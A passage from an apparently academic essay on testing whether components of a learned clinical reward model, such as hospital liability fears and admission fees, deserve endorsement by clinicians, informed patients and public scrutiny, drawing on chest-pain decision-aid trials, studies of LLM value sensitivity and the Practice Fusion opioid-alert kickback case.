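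Twenty-five U.S. physicians answered all 50 cases without seeing one another's answers. In 24 cases, no more than 70% of them chose the same option. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.244. If the physicians chose first and second options about equally often overall, two picked at random would agree in about 62% of cases, compared with 50% by chance.

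These cases were hard by design, so a panel on chest-pain admissions would probably agree more. The physicians also answered each case only once and had no chance to discuss it, so the result describes only their first answers. Reflection might bring them closer together or make the disagreement firmer.

A language model would be a cheaper judge than a panel, and its answers would rarely vary. In January 2026, Chandak and colleagues put each case ten times to 12 models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The median model gave at least nine identical answers out of ten in 82% of cases. The models were no less consistent in the cases that divided the physicians.

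The study also estimated how much weight each respondent gave to four values: respecting the patient's wishes, doing good, avoiding harm and being fair. Like reward inference, it used a logistic formula with a weight for each value. Respect for the patient's wishes received 44% of the weight in the physicians' pooled profile, 17% to 81% in their individual profiles, and 6% in GPT 5.2's. These percentages are rough because they depend on how each option was labelled with the values it promotes, and pairs of physicians who labelled the options independently agreed only 59% of the time. Still, replacing the panel with GPT 5.2 would have given an organiser one confident opinion that put unusually little weight on what patients want.

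That opinion could also change with the next release. When the researchers tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 25 July 2026, it was highly consistent in 46 of the 50 cases, but its usual answer differed from GPT 5.2's in six. A model can help draft cases or point out contradictions in a clinician's answers, but the endorsement has to come from clinicians.

The organiser should set the required level of agreement before seeing any votes. Rawls held that if a third of competent judges decide one way, a third decide the other way and the rest do not know, none of their judgements counts as considered. A threshold of 70%, or 18 votes on a panel of 25, is a reasonable convention, though the theory does not specify it. If clinicians in general were evenly split on keeping a component, a random panel would produce at least 18 votes to keep it about 2% of the time. If 60% of clinicians favoured keeping it, this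 would happen about 15% of the time.

If neither side reaches the threshold, the clinician test has no verdict, and the organiser should report the split. The organiser should also look at who disagreed, because a vote of 18 to 7 means something different if the seven are the ward nurses who look after the patients.

### Whether clinicians can judge their own incentives

The most obvious objection is that doctors may vote out of self-interest, keeping the liability component for their own protection or the fee component for their own income. For *Time is money*, Kraft, Hoff and colleagues (2024) held group interviews with 33 general practitioners in Norway, where most are self-employed and earn about 70% of their income from fees. The doctors readily described colleagues who exploited the system, including some at an out-of-hours clinic who saw around ten patients an hour, but rarely mentioned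 harmful effects of fees on their own decisions. The salaried doctors were not neutral either, and one said that their group provided better care because they were not chasing money.

The best reply is to compare people with different stakes. If doctors who earn more from admissions endorse the fee component and salaried doctors with similar patients reject it, the organiser has good reason to suspect income explains the endorsement. If both groups endorse it, self-interest becomes a weaker explanation. Some doctors also criticise influences that benefit them. One of the Norwegian doctors said he felt guilty whenever he ordered a well-paid 24-hour blood pressure recording. He ordered more of them than many of his colleagues and could not rule out the fee as the reason.

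Most doctors seem less suspicious of themselves than of their colleagues, and honest clinicians may not notice an influence. In the survey by Steinman and colleagues, 61% of the trainees said drug companies' promotions did not influence their own prescribing, but only 16% thought other physicians were equally unaffected. I.M. Matters (2010) reports a smaller gap among practising physicians: about 36% thought gifts or food affected their own prescribing, and 52% thought gifts or food affected their colleagues' prescribing. The review *Interaction and medical inducement between pharmaceutical representatives and physicians* found the same pattern in all 15 studies it covered.

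A strong professional conscience may not protect against this. Sah's *Deep Professionalism* (2024) argues that people who are confident they can resist bias accept conflicts of interest more readily, and cites a study of 400 managers in support.

Most of this research concerns gifts, and doctors may be more aware of some institutional influences than of others. The British figures suggest that doctors readily admit to fearing lawsuits, perhaps because fear is a more respectable motive than money. Fees can also influence doctors in ways they do not connect with payment. Doctors interviewed by Kraft and colleagues said that fees did not decide whether they granted a request for a referral or a sick note. They also said that refusing a request takes longer than granting it, and that they sometimes gave in when they were short of time. Because the fees reward short consultations, they can make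 doctors more lenient even if no doctor thinks about the price of a referral.

The clinician test can avoid this objection because doctors don't have to discover their own motives. The analyst estimates the influence by comparing institutions and tells the panel about it. Clinicians then judge whether doctors in their position should be subject to that influence, without having to admit that it affects them. Similarly, most trainees in the gifts survey thought they were immune to influence, yet more than two thirds agreed that a medical institution could appropriately have rules on dealings with industry. This is another reason to ask about a rule as well as about individual cases.

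Gary Watson raised a deeper problem in 1975, objecting to Frankfurt that a desire about one's desires is still only a desire, so it is unclear why it should have special authority. If medical school teaches both the defensive habit and the belief that good doctors have it, a doctor who reflects will find that the two agree. The habit starts early. *Defensive medicine in dermatological practice* (2025) cites a Chicago survey in which 92% of fourth-year medical students and 96% of third-year residents reported providing extra care of minimal clinical value.

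In the Cleveland study, the odds that physicians rated an order as defensive were about four times as high for those trained in community programmes as for those trained at academic centres. The study included 21 physicians, so this estimate is very imprecise. Community programmes may teach more defensive medicine, but the researchers also suggested that academic centres may teach doctors to order the same tests without thinking of them as defensive. If so, doctors who had thoroughly absorbed the norm would be the least likely to report it.

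Doctors learn to wash their hands in training, so a norm's origin there does not discredit it. A norm should be judged by whether doctors still accept it after they learn where it came from and see how others manage without it. Rawls wanted people to test their judgements against a wide range of alternatives, including ones that might change their minds completely. A panel on liability could hear from doctors who trained in countries where patients rarely sue and consider evidence from American military hospitals, where active-duty patients cannot sue.

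Experience alone may loosen some norms. In the British survey by Ortashi and colleagues, about 61% of consultants reported defensive practice, compared with 87% of junior doctors. But an earlier survey in Wales found the opposite pattern, so seniority is not a reliable way to choose the panel. If every clinician the organiser can find shares a norm, the panel will probably endorse it whatever its merits. Someone outside the profession would be more likely to notice the problem.

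## Asking informed patients

Patients are the obvious outsiders to ask, because they did not pick up the profession's habits in training and they live with the results. They differ in how much a night in hospital matters to them compared with a small risk of a heart attack at home, and they usually know their own preferences better than the doctor does. TCTMD's *Involving Low-Risk Patients in Chest Pain Test Decisions Eases Fears, Saves Money* (2016) reports that the emergency physician Erik Hess used Valerie Billingham's slogan "Nothing about me without me" to open a talk on this choice.

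Clinicians are also poor at guessing what patients think about incentives. *Take patients seriously when they say financial incentives help with adherence* discusses schemes that pay people with major mental illness to keep up their treatment. The patients generally like the payments and worry about them much less than their doctors do. Because this money goes to patients, their attitude is weak evidence of what they think about fees paid to doctors, but the difference in views is a reason not to let clinicians vote on patients' behalf.

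The patient test requires patients to understand a component's source as well as its effects. A patient who knows that staying overnight in hospital occasionally lets doctors catch a heart attack, but not that the hospital earns more when patients stay, understands only the effects.

### This treatment or a standing rule

An organiser can ask a patient at the bedside, "Do you want to stay tonight?", or ask a panel of patients whether software that advises on every low-risk case should give weight to the hospital's legal risk.

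A patient's answer at the bedside is nearly a veto, because a competent adult can refuse admission. But it is weak evidence of what the patient thinks of the component. A woman may stay because her father died of a heart attack, and a man may go home to feed his dog, without either having judged whether the hospital's fear of lawsuits should influence admissions. The panel is asked about the influence itself, and no single panellist has a veto, because the answer will affect everybody's care.

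People seem to accept less individual say over background rules than over their own treatment. *Empirical research related to the ethics of pragmatic clinical trials* reviews studies of what patients want when researchers run trials within routine care. In one study, 73% to 80% of people supported asking for consent in advance when a trial tested approved drugs or procedures in acute care. For some operational studies, such as trials of hand-washing protocols, members of the public thought a general notice was enough. In another study, most kidney patients accepted opting in (84%), having the chance to opt out (82%) or just receiving a notice (81%), but only 66% accepted a trial that nobody told them about.

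Like the hand-washing protocol, a liability component works in the background, but it can affect whether a patient sleeps at home. It therefore makes sense to have a panel judge the component and to offer each patient the choice at the bedside, whatever the panel decides.

### Running the test

A panel on chest pain should include people who have gone to an emergency department with it, both those who stayed and those who went home, and some people who have never gone but might. If the organiser draws 200 people at random, the share who would keep a component has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The organiser should set the required majority beforehand, as with the clinicians, and ask the panel again some weeks later.

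The disclosure starts with risk, which people grasp most easily as a number of patients over a stated period. Hess, Hollander and colleagues (2016) tested a decision aid called Chest Pain Choice in *Shared decision making in patients with low risk chest pain*. The aid is a sheet that the doctor goes through with the patient. It pictures 100 people with similar test results and personal details, and in one version three of them have a heart attack or a "pre-heart attack" within 45 days. A panel would need the harms of admission in the same form, including false alarms and the procedures that follow them.

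Cost has two parts, the patient's own bill and the amount other people pay. The decision aid covers only the first, by warning that a test during the visit may cost more. The organiser can work out the second for a standing rule. In the invented hospital, a liability term of +0.4 raises admissions from about 43 to 52 in every 100 low-risk patients, an increase of about 10 when calculated from the unrounded figures. Quinn and colleagues found that admitted patients cost about $17,000 more on average than discharged patients. At that difference, the liability term adds roughly $1,700 for each low-risk patient who arrives at the hospital. The true figure is probably lower, because the admitted patients were older.

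The incentive comes last, and it can be described without accusing anyone: "This hospital earns more if you stay. If it did not, its doctors would probably send home seven or eight more of every 100 patients like you." Most people seem to want to know about at least some of their doctors' financial interests. *Knowledge, Beliefs and Attitudes of Patients and the General Public* includes an Australian survey in which 84% of 906 patients thought it important for doctors to disclose relevant competing interests. In an American survey of 192 people in waiting rooms, 51% wanted to know about gifts worth more than $100, and 1% about pens and notepads. These surveys asked about money from industry, whereas an admission fee depends directly on what happens to the patient.

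Such disclosure may reduce trust. *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians* compared people in states where public disclosure was new with people in three states that already had it. Trust in one's own physician fell by 0.56 points relative to the comparison states, from an average of 20.5, a small drop of under 3%. *A model of contributors to a trusting patient-physician relationship*, a review, also reports more trust among patients who did not know how their doctor was paid. An organiser still has to disclose the incentive despite this risk, because the test requires patients to understand the source.

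The organiser should ask panellists for a verdict after describing an influence's effects and again after describing its source. Suppose a panellist accepts ten extra admissions per 100 as sensible caution, then objects on hearing that lawsuits explain them. Before taking a final answer, the organiser should point out that the admissions are the same. The panellist may reply that legally motivated caution will keep growing as long as lawsuits do, which is a reasonable ground for changing their mind.

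A decision aid alone does not make people well informed. In the chest-pain trial, patients who used one answered an average of 4.2 out of eight knowledge questions correctly, compared with 3.6 for those who did not. The aid helped much more with the central fact, the patient's own risk, which 65% of users could state to within 10%, compared with 18% of non-users. A panel has more time than an emergency department, so the organiser can ask each member to explain in their own words how many patients the component affects, who benefits and who is worse off, then go over whatever they got wrong. Dropping the members who still struggle would over-represent better-educated people, so it is fairer to report the result both with and without them.

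Some patients would rather not decide, and Chest Pain Choice has a box for those who want the emergency doctor to choose for them. At the bedside, nobody should talk a frightened person out of ticking it. But people who hand a decision to a doctor normally assume that the doctor will make it for their benefit. The organiser should therefore also ask them whether the doctor, when deciding for them, may take the hospital's legal risk or income into account. Anyone who wants to leave that question to the doctor too has abstained. If the organiser counted abstentions as votes to keep, a fee component could be kept because of patients who trusted their doctors to ignore fees.

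### What happened when patients saw their risk

The chest-pain trial ran in six American emergency departments from 2013 to 2015. It enrolled 898 adults whose doctors were considering admitting them to an observation unit for heart tests. A computer randomly assigned 451 patients to a conversation that used the decision aid and 447 to usual care. The researchers did not randomise the 361 clinicians, so the same clinician could treat patients in both groups.

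With the aid, 37% of patients went to the observation unit, compared with 52% under usual care. The paper's 95% confidence interval for this difference, 1.1 to 13.9 percentage points, must be a mistake, because it excludes the difference itself (14.8 points) and also appears beside the stress test result. Recalculating from the percentages gives roughly 8 to 21 points. Fewer patients in the aid group had a stress test within 30 days (38% against 46%), and a larger share of those tested had the test as outpatients. Conversations averaged 4.4 minutes with the aid and 3.1 minutes without it.

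An earlier single-hospital trial, *The chest pain choice decision aid* (2012), found a similar effect in 204 patients. There, 58% of those who used the aid chose observation and stress testing, compared with 77% of those who did not. No patient in either group had a major cardiac event after discharge.

In the larger trial, no harm was attributed to the aid. One patient in the aid group had a heart attack after leaving hospital, but had chosen admission and had a stress test that doctors read as negative. The safety board judged the event unrelated to the aid. The American College of Cardiology's *Chest Pain Choice* (2016) cautions that the trial was too small to compare clinical outcomes. Hess and colleagues calculated a 78% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points in major cardiac events, but these patients' average risk of acute coronary syndrome was itself under 4%.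 Even if the aid caused no such events among 451 patients, its true rate of harm could be as high as about seven in 1,000.

The fall in admissions does not by itself show that informed patients rejected both the liability and fee terms, although the figures are similar. The invented hospital admits 52% of its low-risk patients, as the doctors in the usual-care group did. Without the two terms it would admit 35%, close to the 37% among informed patients in the trial.

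The trial cannot support this conclusion. The law and the fees were the same for both groups, and the sheet mentioned neither lawsuits nor what the hospital earned. The aid changed several things at once. It told patients their risk, and it gave their doctors the calculated figure, which doctors in the other group did not receive. Doctors may also have worried less about lawsuits after sharing the decision. Hess and colleagues cite a finding that patients were 19% more likely to blame their doctor for a bad outcome for each additional point on a 100-point scale of uncertainty about the decision. The aid lowered the average score by 2.9 points. Part of its effect could therefore have come from doctors seeing less risk of a lawsuit, even though the liability component was still there.

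To separate these explanations, a trial would have to vary the incentive as well as the information. Researchers could test the same aid in military hospitals, where only some patients can sue, or show half the patients how the hospital earns its money.

A later trial suggests that information does not always reduce care. Hess, Homme and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of the Head Computed Tomography Choice Decision Aid in Parents*, studied 971 children with minor head injuries at seven emergency departments. All had one or two warning signs that put them at intermediate risk, where either a scan or watching the child at home is an option. This time the researchers randomised the clinicians, so that doctors would not apply what they had learned from the aid to other families.

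Doctors scanned 22% of the children whose parents saw the aid and 24% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Parents who saw the aid knew more, with 6.2 correct answers out of ten compared with 5.3 for the others, and they trusted the doctor slightly more. Doctors missed no important brain injuries in either group.

Hess and colleagues point out that all seven departments already used a rule for identifying children who do not need a scan, whereas no such rule was in consistent use before the chest-pain trial. The rule may already have removed many of the scans that informed parents would have declined. This institutional influence may have served patients well. But the fact that scanning did not change does not show that parents endorsed any legal caution that remained, because nobody asked them about it.

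### When the patient is a doctor

Some patients already have a doctor's knowledge, which no leaflet can give. Johnson and Rehavi (2016), in *Physicians Treating Physicians*, compared mothers who were physicians with other mothers from educated families. American obstetricians usually earn more for a caesarean than for a vaginal birth, and during labour most women have to rely on the obstetrician's judgement about whether to operate.

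Their model shows how knowledge could weaken a fee. Let z measure how much a woman needs a caesarean and z̄ be the level at which the operation becomes the better option for her health. The obstetrician earns an extra profit π from operating and puts the chance that the patient knows what she needs at p. Informed patients refuse unnecessary surgery and resent bad advice. In the simplest version, the obstetrician recommends a caesarean once z reaches

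z̄ − π(1 − p)/(2p)

With π set to 1, the threshold drops 1.5 units below the medically best level if p is one quarter, 0.5 units if p is one half, and about 0.06 units if p is 0.9. If p is 1, the fee has no effect. Where caesareans lose money, π is negative, so the threshold rises and uninformed women get too few caesareans.

Johnson and Rehavi tested this on about 580,000 first births in California, including 3,286 to physicians. They estimated that physician mothers had roughly 10% fewer caesareans overall. In the main California comparison, physician mothers' caesarean rate was 2.1 percentage points lower, against an average of about 29%. The whole gap came from caesareans that doctors decided on after labour had begun, so a dislike of planned caesareans does not explain it. In Texas, physician mothers in the specialties closest to childbirth had rates about four percentage points lower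 than mothers without medical training, while other physicians' rates were only slightly lower.

Payment mattered mainly for mothers who were not physicians. Some California hospitals belong to a health maintenance organisation, an insurer that runs its own hospitals and pays nearly all its doctors a salary. A caesarean therefore costs the insurer money. Mothers who were not physicians had a caesarean rate almost five percentage points lower in these hospitals than elsewhere. Physician mothers had about the same rate in both kinds of hospital after adjustment for risk, but only 520 of them gave birth in the insurer's hospitals, so this estimate is imprecise and doesn't rule out a rate nearly four points lower there.

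Obstetricians may also fear lawsuits less from fellow physicians, but that would not easily explain why the patient's specialty mattered, and the gap was if anything larger in Texas, where malpractice law favours doctors more. Johnson and Rehavi could not rule out that obstetricians simply take more care with colleagues. Outside the insurer's hospitals, physician mothers had fewer serious tears and infections, so they do not seem to have avoided surgery by accepting more dangerous labours. Non-physicians at the insurer's hospitals had fewer caesareans but more tears and heavy bleeding, which suggests that replacing one payment incentive with its opposite can create a different problem.

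A second study suggests that medical knowledge has a much smaller effect. In 2021, Michael Frakes, Jonathan Gruber and Anupam Jena compared physicians who were patients themselves with similar patients who weren't physicians. They chose services on which experts agreed, and checked whether the physicians received more of the recommended ones and fewer of the wasteful ones. The physicians did only slightly better.

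Swedish records support the same conclusion. *A Taste of Their Own Medicine* (Finkelstein, Persson and colleagues, 2022) examined 63 medication guidelines. Patients with no doctor in the family followed them 54.4% of the time, and doctors and their close relatives followed them 3.8 percentage points less often. In the working paper, the gap was larger for recommendations with a weaker clinical motivation, so some of the doctors and relatives were probably using their own judgement.

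These findings are compatible because the patients had different things to do. A woman in labour has to question one recommendation, when guidelines are often vague and a fee may be influencing the advice. Knowledge helps her a great deal. When there is an agreed guideline, the doctor has probably already recommended the right thing, and the patient has to book the appointment or take a pill every morning. Patients who are doctors also forget to take their pills, so their knowledge helps them less here.

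The caesarean results suggest that informed patients would tend to reject a fee component that lowers the threshold for surgery. They also imply that the size of this component varies among patients. An estimate that pools all mothers will be too small for uninformed women and too large for mothers who are physicians, so the component statement should report the fee effect separately for groups with different access to medical knowledge.

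The guideline studies are a reason not to infer a patient's judgment from behaviour. Someone who skips a blood-pressure pill may still want the clinic to keep its reminder protocol, and would say so if asked. An organiser also should not assume that better information will lead patients to agree with the experts, since the Swedish doctors knew more than most people and followed the guidelines less.

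An organiser could also ask physicians what they would want as patients, which is cheaper than teaching medicine to a panel. Johnson and Rehavi cite a Swiss survey in which physicians were a third less likely than other people to report having had one of seven major operations. But doctors tend to be richer than most patients and find it easier to get help if something goes wrong at home, so their answers can supplement a patient panel but not replace it.

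### Giving the patient's values to a machine

A panel produces one verdict for everybody. A system that also took account of each patient's stated values could leave more of the decision to the individual, provided that its recommendations changed in response to those values. Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, tested whether this happens with four language models: GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1.

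Each model received two short case descriptions, one of a cancer patient and one of a patient with chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Basu added either one of 12 statements of what the patient wanted, such as a preference for quality of life over length of life, or a note that the patient had stated no preference. That made 104 trials. The models rated how aggressive their own recommendations were on a scale from 1 to 5.

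In every trial that included a preference, the models acknowledged it, but their ratings moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points, or 13% to 27% of the four-point maximum. (The paper also gives a range of 3% to 7%, which does not fit its own index.) Ratings moved in the expected direction in 62.5% of the relevant cases for Gemini 3 Pro and in all of them for DeepSeek-R1. Statements about risk had the most effect and statements about autonomy the least. When Basu told GPT-5.2 to list the patient's values before reasoning about the case, its ratings moved slightly less than without that instruction.

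A small shift can be correct, because a patient's dislike of risk should not change the advice if one option is clearly safer. The study also used only two cases, ran each combination once and relied on the models' own ratings, which no clinician checked. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since, so the scores are out of date. The method is still useful for testing a learned reward, because an engineer can change only the patient's stated preference and see whether the recommendation changes, without relying on an explanation that mentions the preference.

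The models also had different defaults. When the patient with chest discomfort stated no preference, GPT-5.2 rated the aggressiveness of its recommendation 4, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet rated its own 2. A patient who states no preference receives the system's default, so somebody still has to decide what that default should be.

### Costs to others, framing and outvoted patients

Patients do not bear all the consequences of their choices. As Johnson and Rehavi note, insured patients pay only part of the price of their care, so even a perfectly informed patient may want more care than is worth its full price. A fully insured patient with chest pain could reasonably accept a $17,000 overnight stay for a tiny gain in safety. The problem is worse with antibiotics, because one person's prescription can breed resistance that harms other people.

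Asking patients about a standing rule answers part of this objection. People who share an insurance scheme pay for one another's admissions, so a panel of its members can weigh the extra $1,700 per visit against the heart attacks it might catch. At the bedside, the same people would have no reason to consider the premium. But the patient test is still incomplete, however well the organiser runs it, because it leaves out harms that fall outside the scheme. A doctor who faces more lawsuits after the hospital removes the liability component has no vote on a patient panel, and neither does a stranger with a resistant infection.

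The clinician or the leaflet may also create the preference that the test then records. Chest Pain Choice shows how many small decisions go into an apparently neutral page. Its designers rounded risks up, so a patient with a 2.3% risk saw a risk of 3 in 100, and the text warned that the pain might be a sign of a future heart attack. Both choices favour admission. The reminder about cost and the offer of an appointment within 72 hours favour going home. Trained observers also scored how far doctors involved patients in the decision, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 18 with the aid and 8 without it, so doctors still had a lot of influence over even the "informed choices" in the trial.

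Every presentation has some framing, and usual care has a lot of it. An organiser can at least measure its effect by giving random halves of the panel different versions, for example one that leads with the three people who fall ill and one that leads with the 97 who do not. Someone other than the treating doctor should present both. If the two halves reach different majorities, the panel has no settled view and the organiser should report no verdict. This check would not detect framing that both versions share, so it is a good idea to have people who disagree about the component write one version each.

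Majorities can also override people with unusual needs. In the chest-pain trial, 37% of patients who used the aid still went to the observation unit. A reward estimated from that group would, on average, be about 0.5 lower for observation than for going home on the logistic scale. A system that maximised it would send everyone home, including the people who had looked at their risk and decided to stay. A reward estimated from the usual-care records would have led to the opposite error of sending everyone to the unit.

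The remedy is to make the patient's answer an input to the reward. If a woman says she would lie awake all night at home, the system can raise the value of admission for her without raising it for the next patient. The engineer can then check the response as Basu did. This still leaves out people who cannot easily state a preference. The chest-pain researchers excluded 302 people who could not use the decision aid, for example because of dementia or a learning barrier, and the head-injury trial excluded parents who did not speak English. Patients like these will usually get the default, so the organiser should seek out their relatives and interpreters for the panel that sets it, and publish their votes separately from the total.

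## Stating the reason in public

A vote by clinicians or patients leaves out other people the component affects, and the voters do not have to give a reason those people could accept. The publicity test requires the hospital to give such a reason and allows anyone affected to question it and appeal.

Immanuel Kant proposed an early version of this test in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if it could succeed only while its principle stayed secret. He added that passing the test did not make a principle right, because a ruler with overwhelming power has no need to hide anything. Rawls required people choosing principles of justice behind his veil of ignorance to assume that everyone would know the principles they chose. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he developed the idea of public reason, which holds that on basic political questions,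 citizens should offer one another reasons that people of different faiths and philosophies could reasonably accept.

### Accountability for reasonableness

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin used similar ideas to develop *accountability for reasonableness*, a procedure for addressing disagreements about which limits on health care are fair. Rid's *Justice and procedure* adapts one of Daniels's examples, in which a health provider considers paying for high-dose chemotherapy with stem-cell support. Early data suggest that about 60% of patients with advanced cancer and no other options would live two months longer with the treatment. It is expensive, and the money could pay for something more effective. Some people would spend the money where it does the most good, while others would give desperate patients a last chance.

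Daniels (2000), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, regards this kind of disagreement as reasonable. People differ about how much priority the worst off should have, and about whether many small benefits can outweigh a few large ones. Some countries appointed national commissions to write principles, but the principles were too general to settle real cases. Daniels proposes agreeing instead on a fair way of deciding, one that meets four conditions.

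The publicity condition requires an institution to make its decisions, and the reasons for them, available to everyone they affect. Daniels (1999), in *Decisions about access to health care and accountability for reasonableness*, includes indirect decisions, such as insurers' incentives that induce doctors to provide fewer or different services. *Communication of bed allocation decisions in a critical care unit* cites two earlier studies that found deficiencies in publicity and appeals in intensive-care units. A family might, for example, hear only that the unit is full and never learn how the staff decided who got the last bed.

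Under the relevance condition, a reason counts only if fair-minded people, meaning people who want terms that everyone can accept, see it as relevant to meeting patients' needs fairly with limited resources. In the chemotherapy case, both "these patients have no other chance" and "the money would help others more" qualify. Daniels excludes religious reasons, and he doesn't accept the mere fact that a decision disadvantages someone as a reason against it. Daniels and Sabin (2008), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, add that wider requirements of justice, such as a ban on discrimination, still apply.

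Revision and appeal come next. Daniels discusses two Ontario committees that advised on new technologies for cancer and heart disease. When the committees revised their decisions, the decisions became more sensitive to differences between patients, but he thought the people affected also needed a way to appeal. An appeal requires a definite decision. In Kenya, a government panel proposed a package of health benefits, but senior politicians did not adopt it. A participant in *A qualitative evaluation of priority-setting by the Health Benefits Package Advisory Panel* said that "there was nothing to appeal".

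Finally, the enforcement condition requires somebody to make sure the institution meets the other three. A hospital might publish its rule on the chemotherapy and then quietly make exceptions for well-connected patients. Daniels, Porteny and Urritia (2016), in *Expanded HTA*, suggest that in countries with a legal right to health care, courts can examine whether the reasons for a policy are fair and consistently applied. Where an expert body can only make recommendations, Daniels and colleagues would require officials who reject one to explain why.

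Daniels and Sabin designed these conditions for decisions that limit care, whereas fear of lawsuits often leads clinicians to provide more of it. The conditions still apply, because an unnecessary admission uses a bed and thousands of dollars that could have helped somebody else.

### Five steps for a reward component

The organiser can turn the four conditions into steps, starting with the component statement.

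1. *Write the reason.* Someone who makes or manages the decisions should supply it, because an outsider can easily guess wrong. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, give an example from chatbot training. A user complained of "a flurk in my glooben", and a human rater preferred the longer of two polite replies. It would be natural to conclude that the rater liked detail, but the rater's note shows that the shorter reply had seemed snarky and dismissive.
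2. *Say who must find it relevant.* The list comes from the statement's entries for who gains and who bears the cost. For chest pain it includes patients, emergency doctors, ward staff, and whoever pays the bill. People waiting for a bed belong on it too, although they never appear in the records of chest-pain visits.
3. *Publish it.* The hospital publishes the reason with the component's size and the evidence for it, in a place where patients will see it before they rely on the system. "Our software considers many factors" would not be enough.
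4. *Open an appeal.* A patient needs a quick way to challenge tonight's recommendation, and anyone affected needs a slower way to challenge the rule. The Kenyan panel took outside comments by email and at meetings, but it had only 60 days for the whole process. A hospital should keep the second route open for as long as it uses the component.
5. *Name who enforces the result.* This person or body must be able to order a change to the reward and then check that the software in use matches the published version. The department that earns the admission fees shouldn't have the job.

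### Two reasons for the same admission

A hospital might admit a patient with chest pain who has a 2% chance of a heart problem that doctors would catch overnight but miss if the patient went home. It could explain the decision by saying "we admit because we might be sued" or "we admit because a missed heart attack is worse than a wasted night".

The lawsuit reason passes Kant's test, because everybody knows that hospitals fear lawsuits, and the fear would influence doctors just as much after it was announced. But the reason fails the relevance condition, because a patient learns from it only how the hospital benefits. If disadvantaging someone is not enough to count against a rule, benefiting the hospital should not be enough to count in its favour.

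The hospital could reply that payouts use up money meant for patients, a claim anyone can check. By Quinn and colleagues' figures, the average payout over a missed case is $2.3 million and an admission costs about $17,000 more than a discharge, so the policy would have to prevent one payout for every 135 extra admissions to break even. Even then, the savings would go to the hospital or its malpractice insurer, while patients and health insurers would pay for the admissions and so have little reason to accept the exchange.

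The heart-attack reason is clearly relevant to everyone, but it is too vague as it stands. A missed heart attack is also worse than a wasted week, so the sentence could justify admitting every patient who walks in. To make it usable, the hospital has to publish a number. Let p be the chance that a night in hospital catches a heart attack that doctors would otherwise miss, and let L be the number of wasted nights that are together as bad as one missed heart attack. Admission is then worthwhile if

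p·L > 1 − p

The left side is the expected benefit of admission, and the right side is the chance that the night is wasted. Both are measured in units of one wasted night. If L is 100, the hospital should admit patients whose p is above 1/101, or just under 1%. It would keep the patient with a 2% chance and send home someone with a 0.2% chance. People can argue that 100 is too high or too low and check whether the hospital uses a similar figure for other conditions.

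The same admission therefore fails under the lawsuit reason and passes under the heart-attack reason. But the hospital cannot use the heart-attack reason to justify the liability term of +0.4. In the invented hospital, the patient-outcome term of −0.6 already includes both the heart attacks that doctors catch and the nights that patients waste, so the heart attacks would be counted twice. If people think the doctors gave missed heart attacks too little weight, the engineer should correct the outcome term.

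### The paid opioid alert

Practice Fusion sold electronic health records software that also showed doctors alerts about treatment. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* (2020), the company asked a major opioid manufacturer for nearly $1 million for an alert that would cause doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. Practice Fusion promoted the alert to the manufacturer as a good investment, and the manufacturer's marketing department paid for the alert and helped design it.

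The company admitted to taking kickbacks for this alert and agreed to pay over $26 million in criminal fines and forfeiture. It settled civil claims for a further $118.6 million. These included allegations about 13 other arrangements with drug companies and about false statements made to get its software certified. Prosecutors alleged that drug companies had helped choose the guidelines behind some alerts, decide when they would appear, and draft their wording. The civil claims remain allegations, except for what the company admitted.

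This is close to a pure case of Kant's test. Doctors relied on the software for unbiased medical information. If the alert had carried the line "an opioid manufacturer's marketing department paid for this message so that you would prescribe more of its drugs", most doctors would surely have ignored it, and the manufacturer would have had no reason to pay for it. Fear of lawsuits, by contrast, can pass this test and still fail the relevance test.

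The case also shows why a hospital should investigate a component's source before asking anyone to vote on it. Between 2014 and 2019, doctors who used the software wrote many prescriptions after seeing alerts that drug companies had helped design. The Justice Department does not say how many of those prescriptions the alerts caused. In a reward learned from those records, any effect of the alerts could easily be mistaken for a clinical judgement about pain.

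Two of the remedies closely match steps in the publicity test. Practice Fusion had to put documents about its unlawful conduct on a public website and hire an independent oversight organisation to approve any sponsored alert before doctors saw it.

### Labels for a system's values

A developer can also give a system a commercial viewpoint without any bribery. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) describes a 14-year-old boy at the tenth percentile for height whose parents might want growth hormone for him. His hormone level peaked at 8 in a stimulation test, below the normal cut-off of 10 in the United States but above the 7 that many other countries use. The researchers gave the case to GPT-4 and told it to act as the doctor, the insurer or the parents. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) reports that in such a case GPT-4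 recommended treatment as a hormone specialist and gave a scientifically grounded argument for refusing it as an insurer.

Newer models have long since overtaken GPT-4, but the problem it illustrated remains. *The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI* (Goldberg, Balicer, Bhat and colleagues, NEJM AI, 2026) proposed that medical AI tools carry "Values In the Model" labels. The University of Minnesota Consortium's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* describes the paper as part of the Responsible AI for Social and Ethical Healthcare project.

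Goldberg and colleagues imagine a 60-year-old man with lower back pain. A system that reflects the priorities of a fee-for-service hospital recommends an MRI to rule out rare but serious conditions, and the scan also earns the hospital money. A system tuned by an insurer recommends waiting and suggests that physical therapy could speed his recovery. Both recommendations are clinically defensible, so neither the man nor his doctor can tell from the advice alone that money influenced it.

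On the label, developers would disclose whether they had built the system to take a particular viewpoint, for example by training it to recommend more procedures. Testers would report how the system behaved on a library of cases in which values conflict, and what clinicians, patients, insurers and other groups chose in the same cases. A buyer could then see whether a system usually agreed with insurers and often disagreed with patients.

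One of the test cases concerns a young woman in hospital with heart complications from anorexia. She refuses nutritional supplements and has not eaten more over the past 24 hours, although her weight is stable. The question is whether doctors should insert a feeding tube against her will. Of the clinicians who answered, 47% put her autonomy first and 53% put preventing imminent harm first. Answers from 14 language models also varied, and some mentioned liability.

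Both of the clinicians' reasons would pass the relevance condition, so a label could record their disagreement without resolving it. A concern about the hospital's liability would fail the condition because it gives the woman no reason to accept either outcome.

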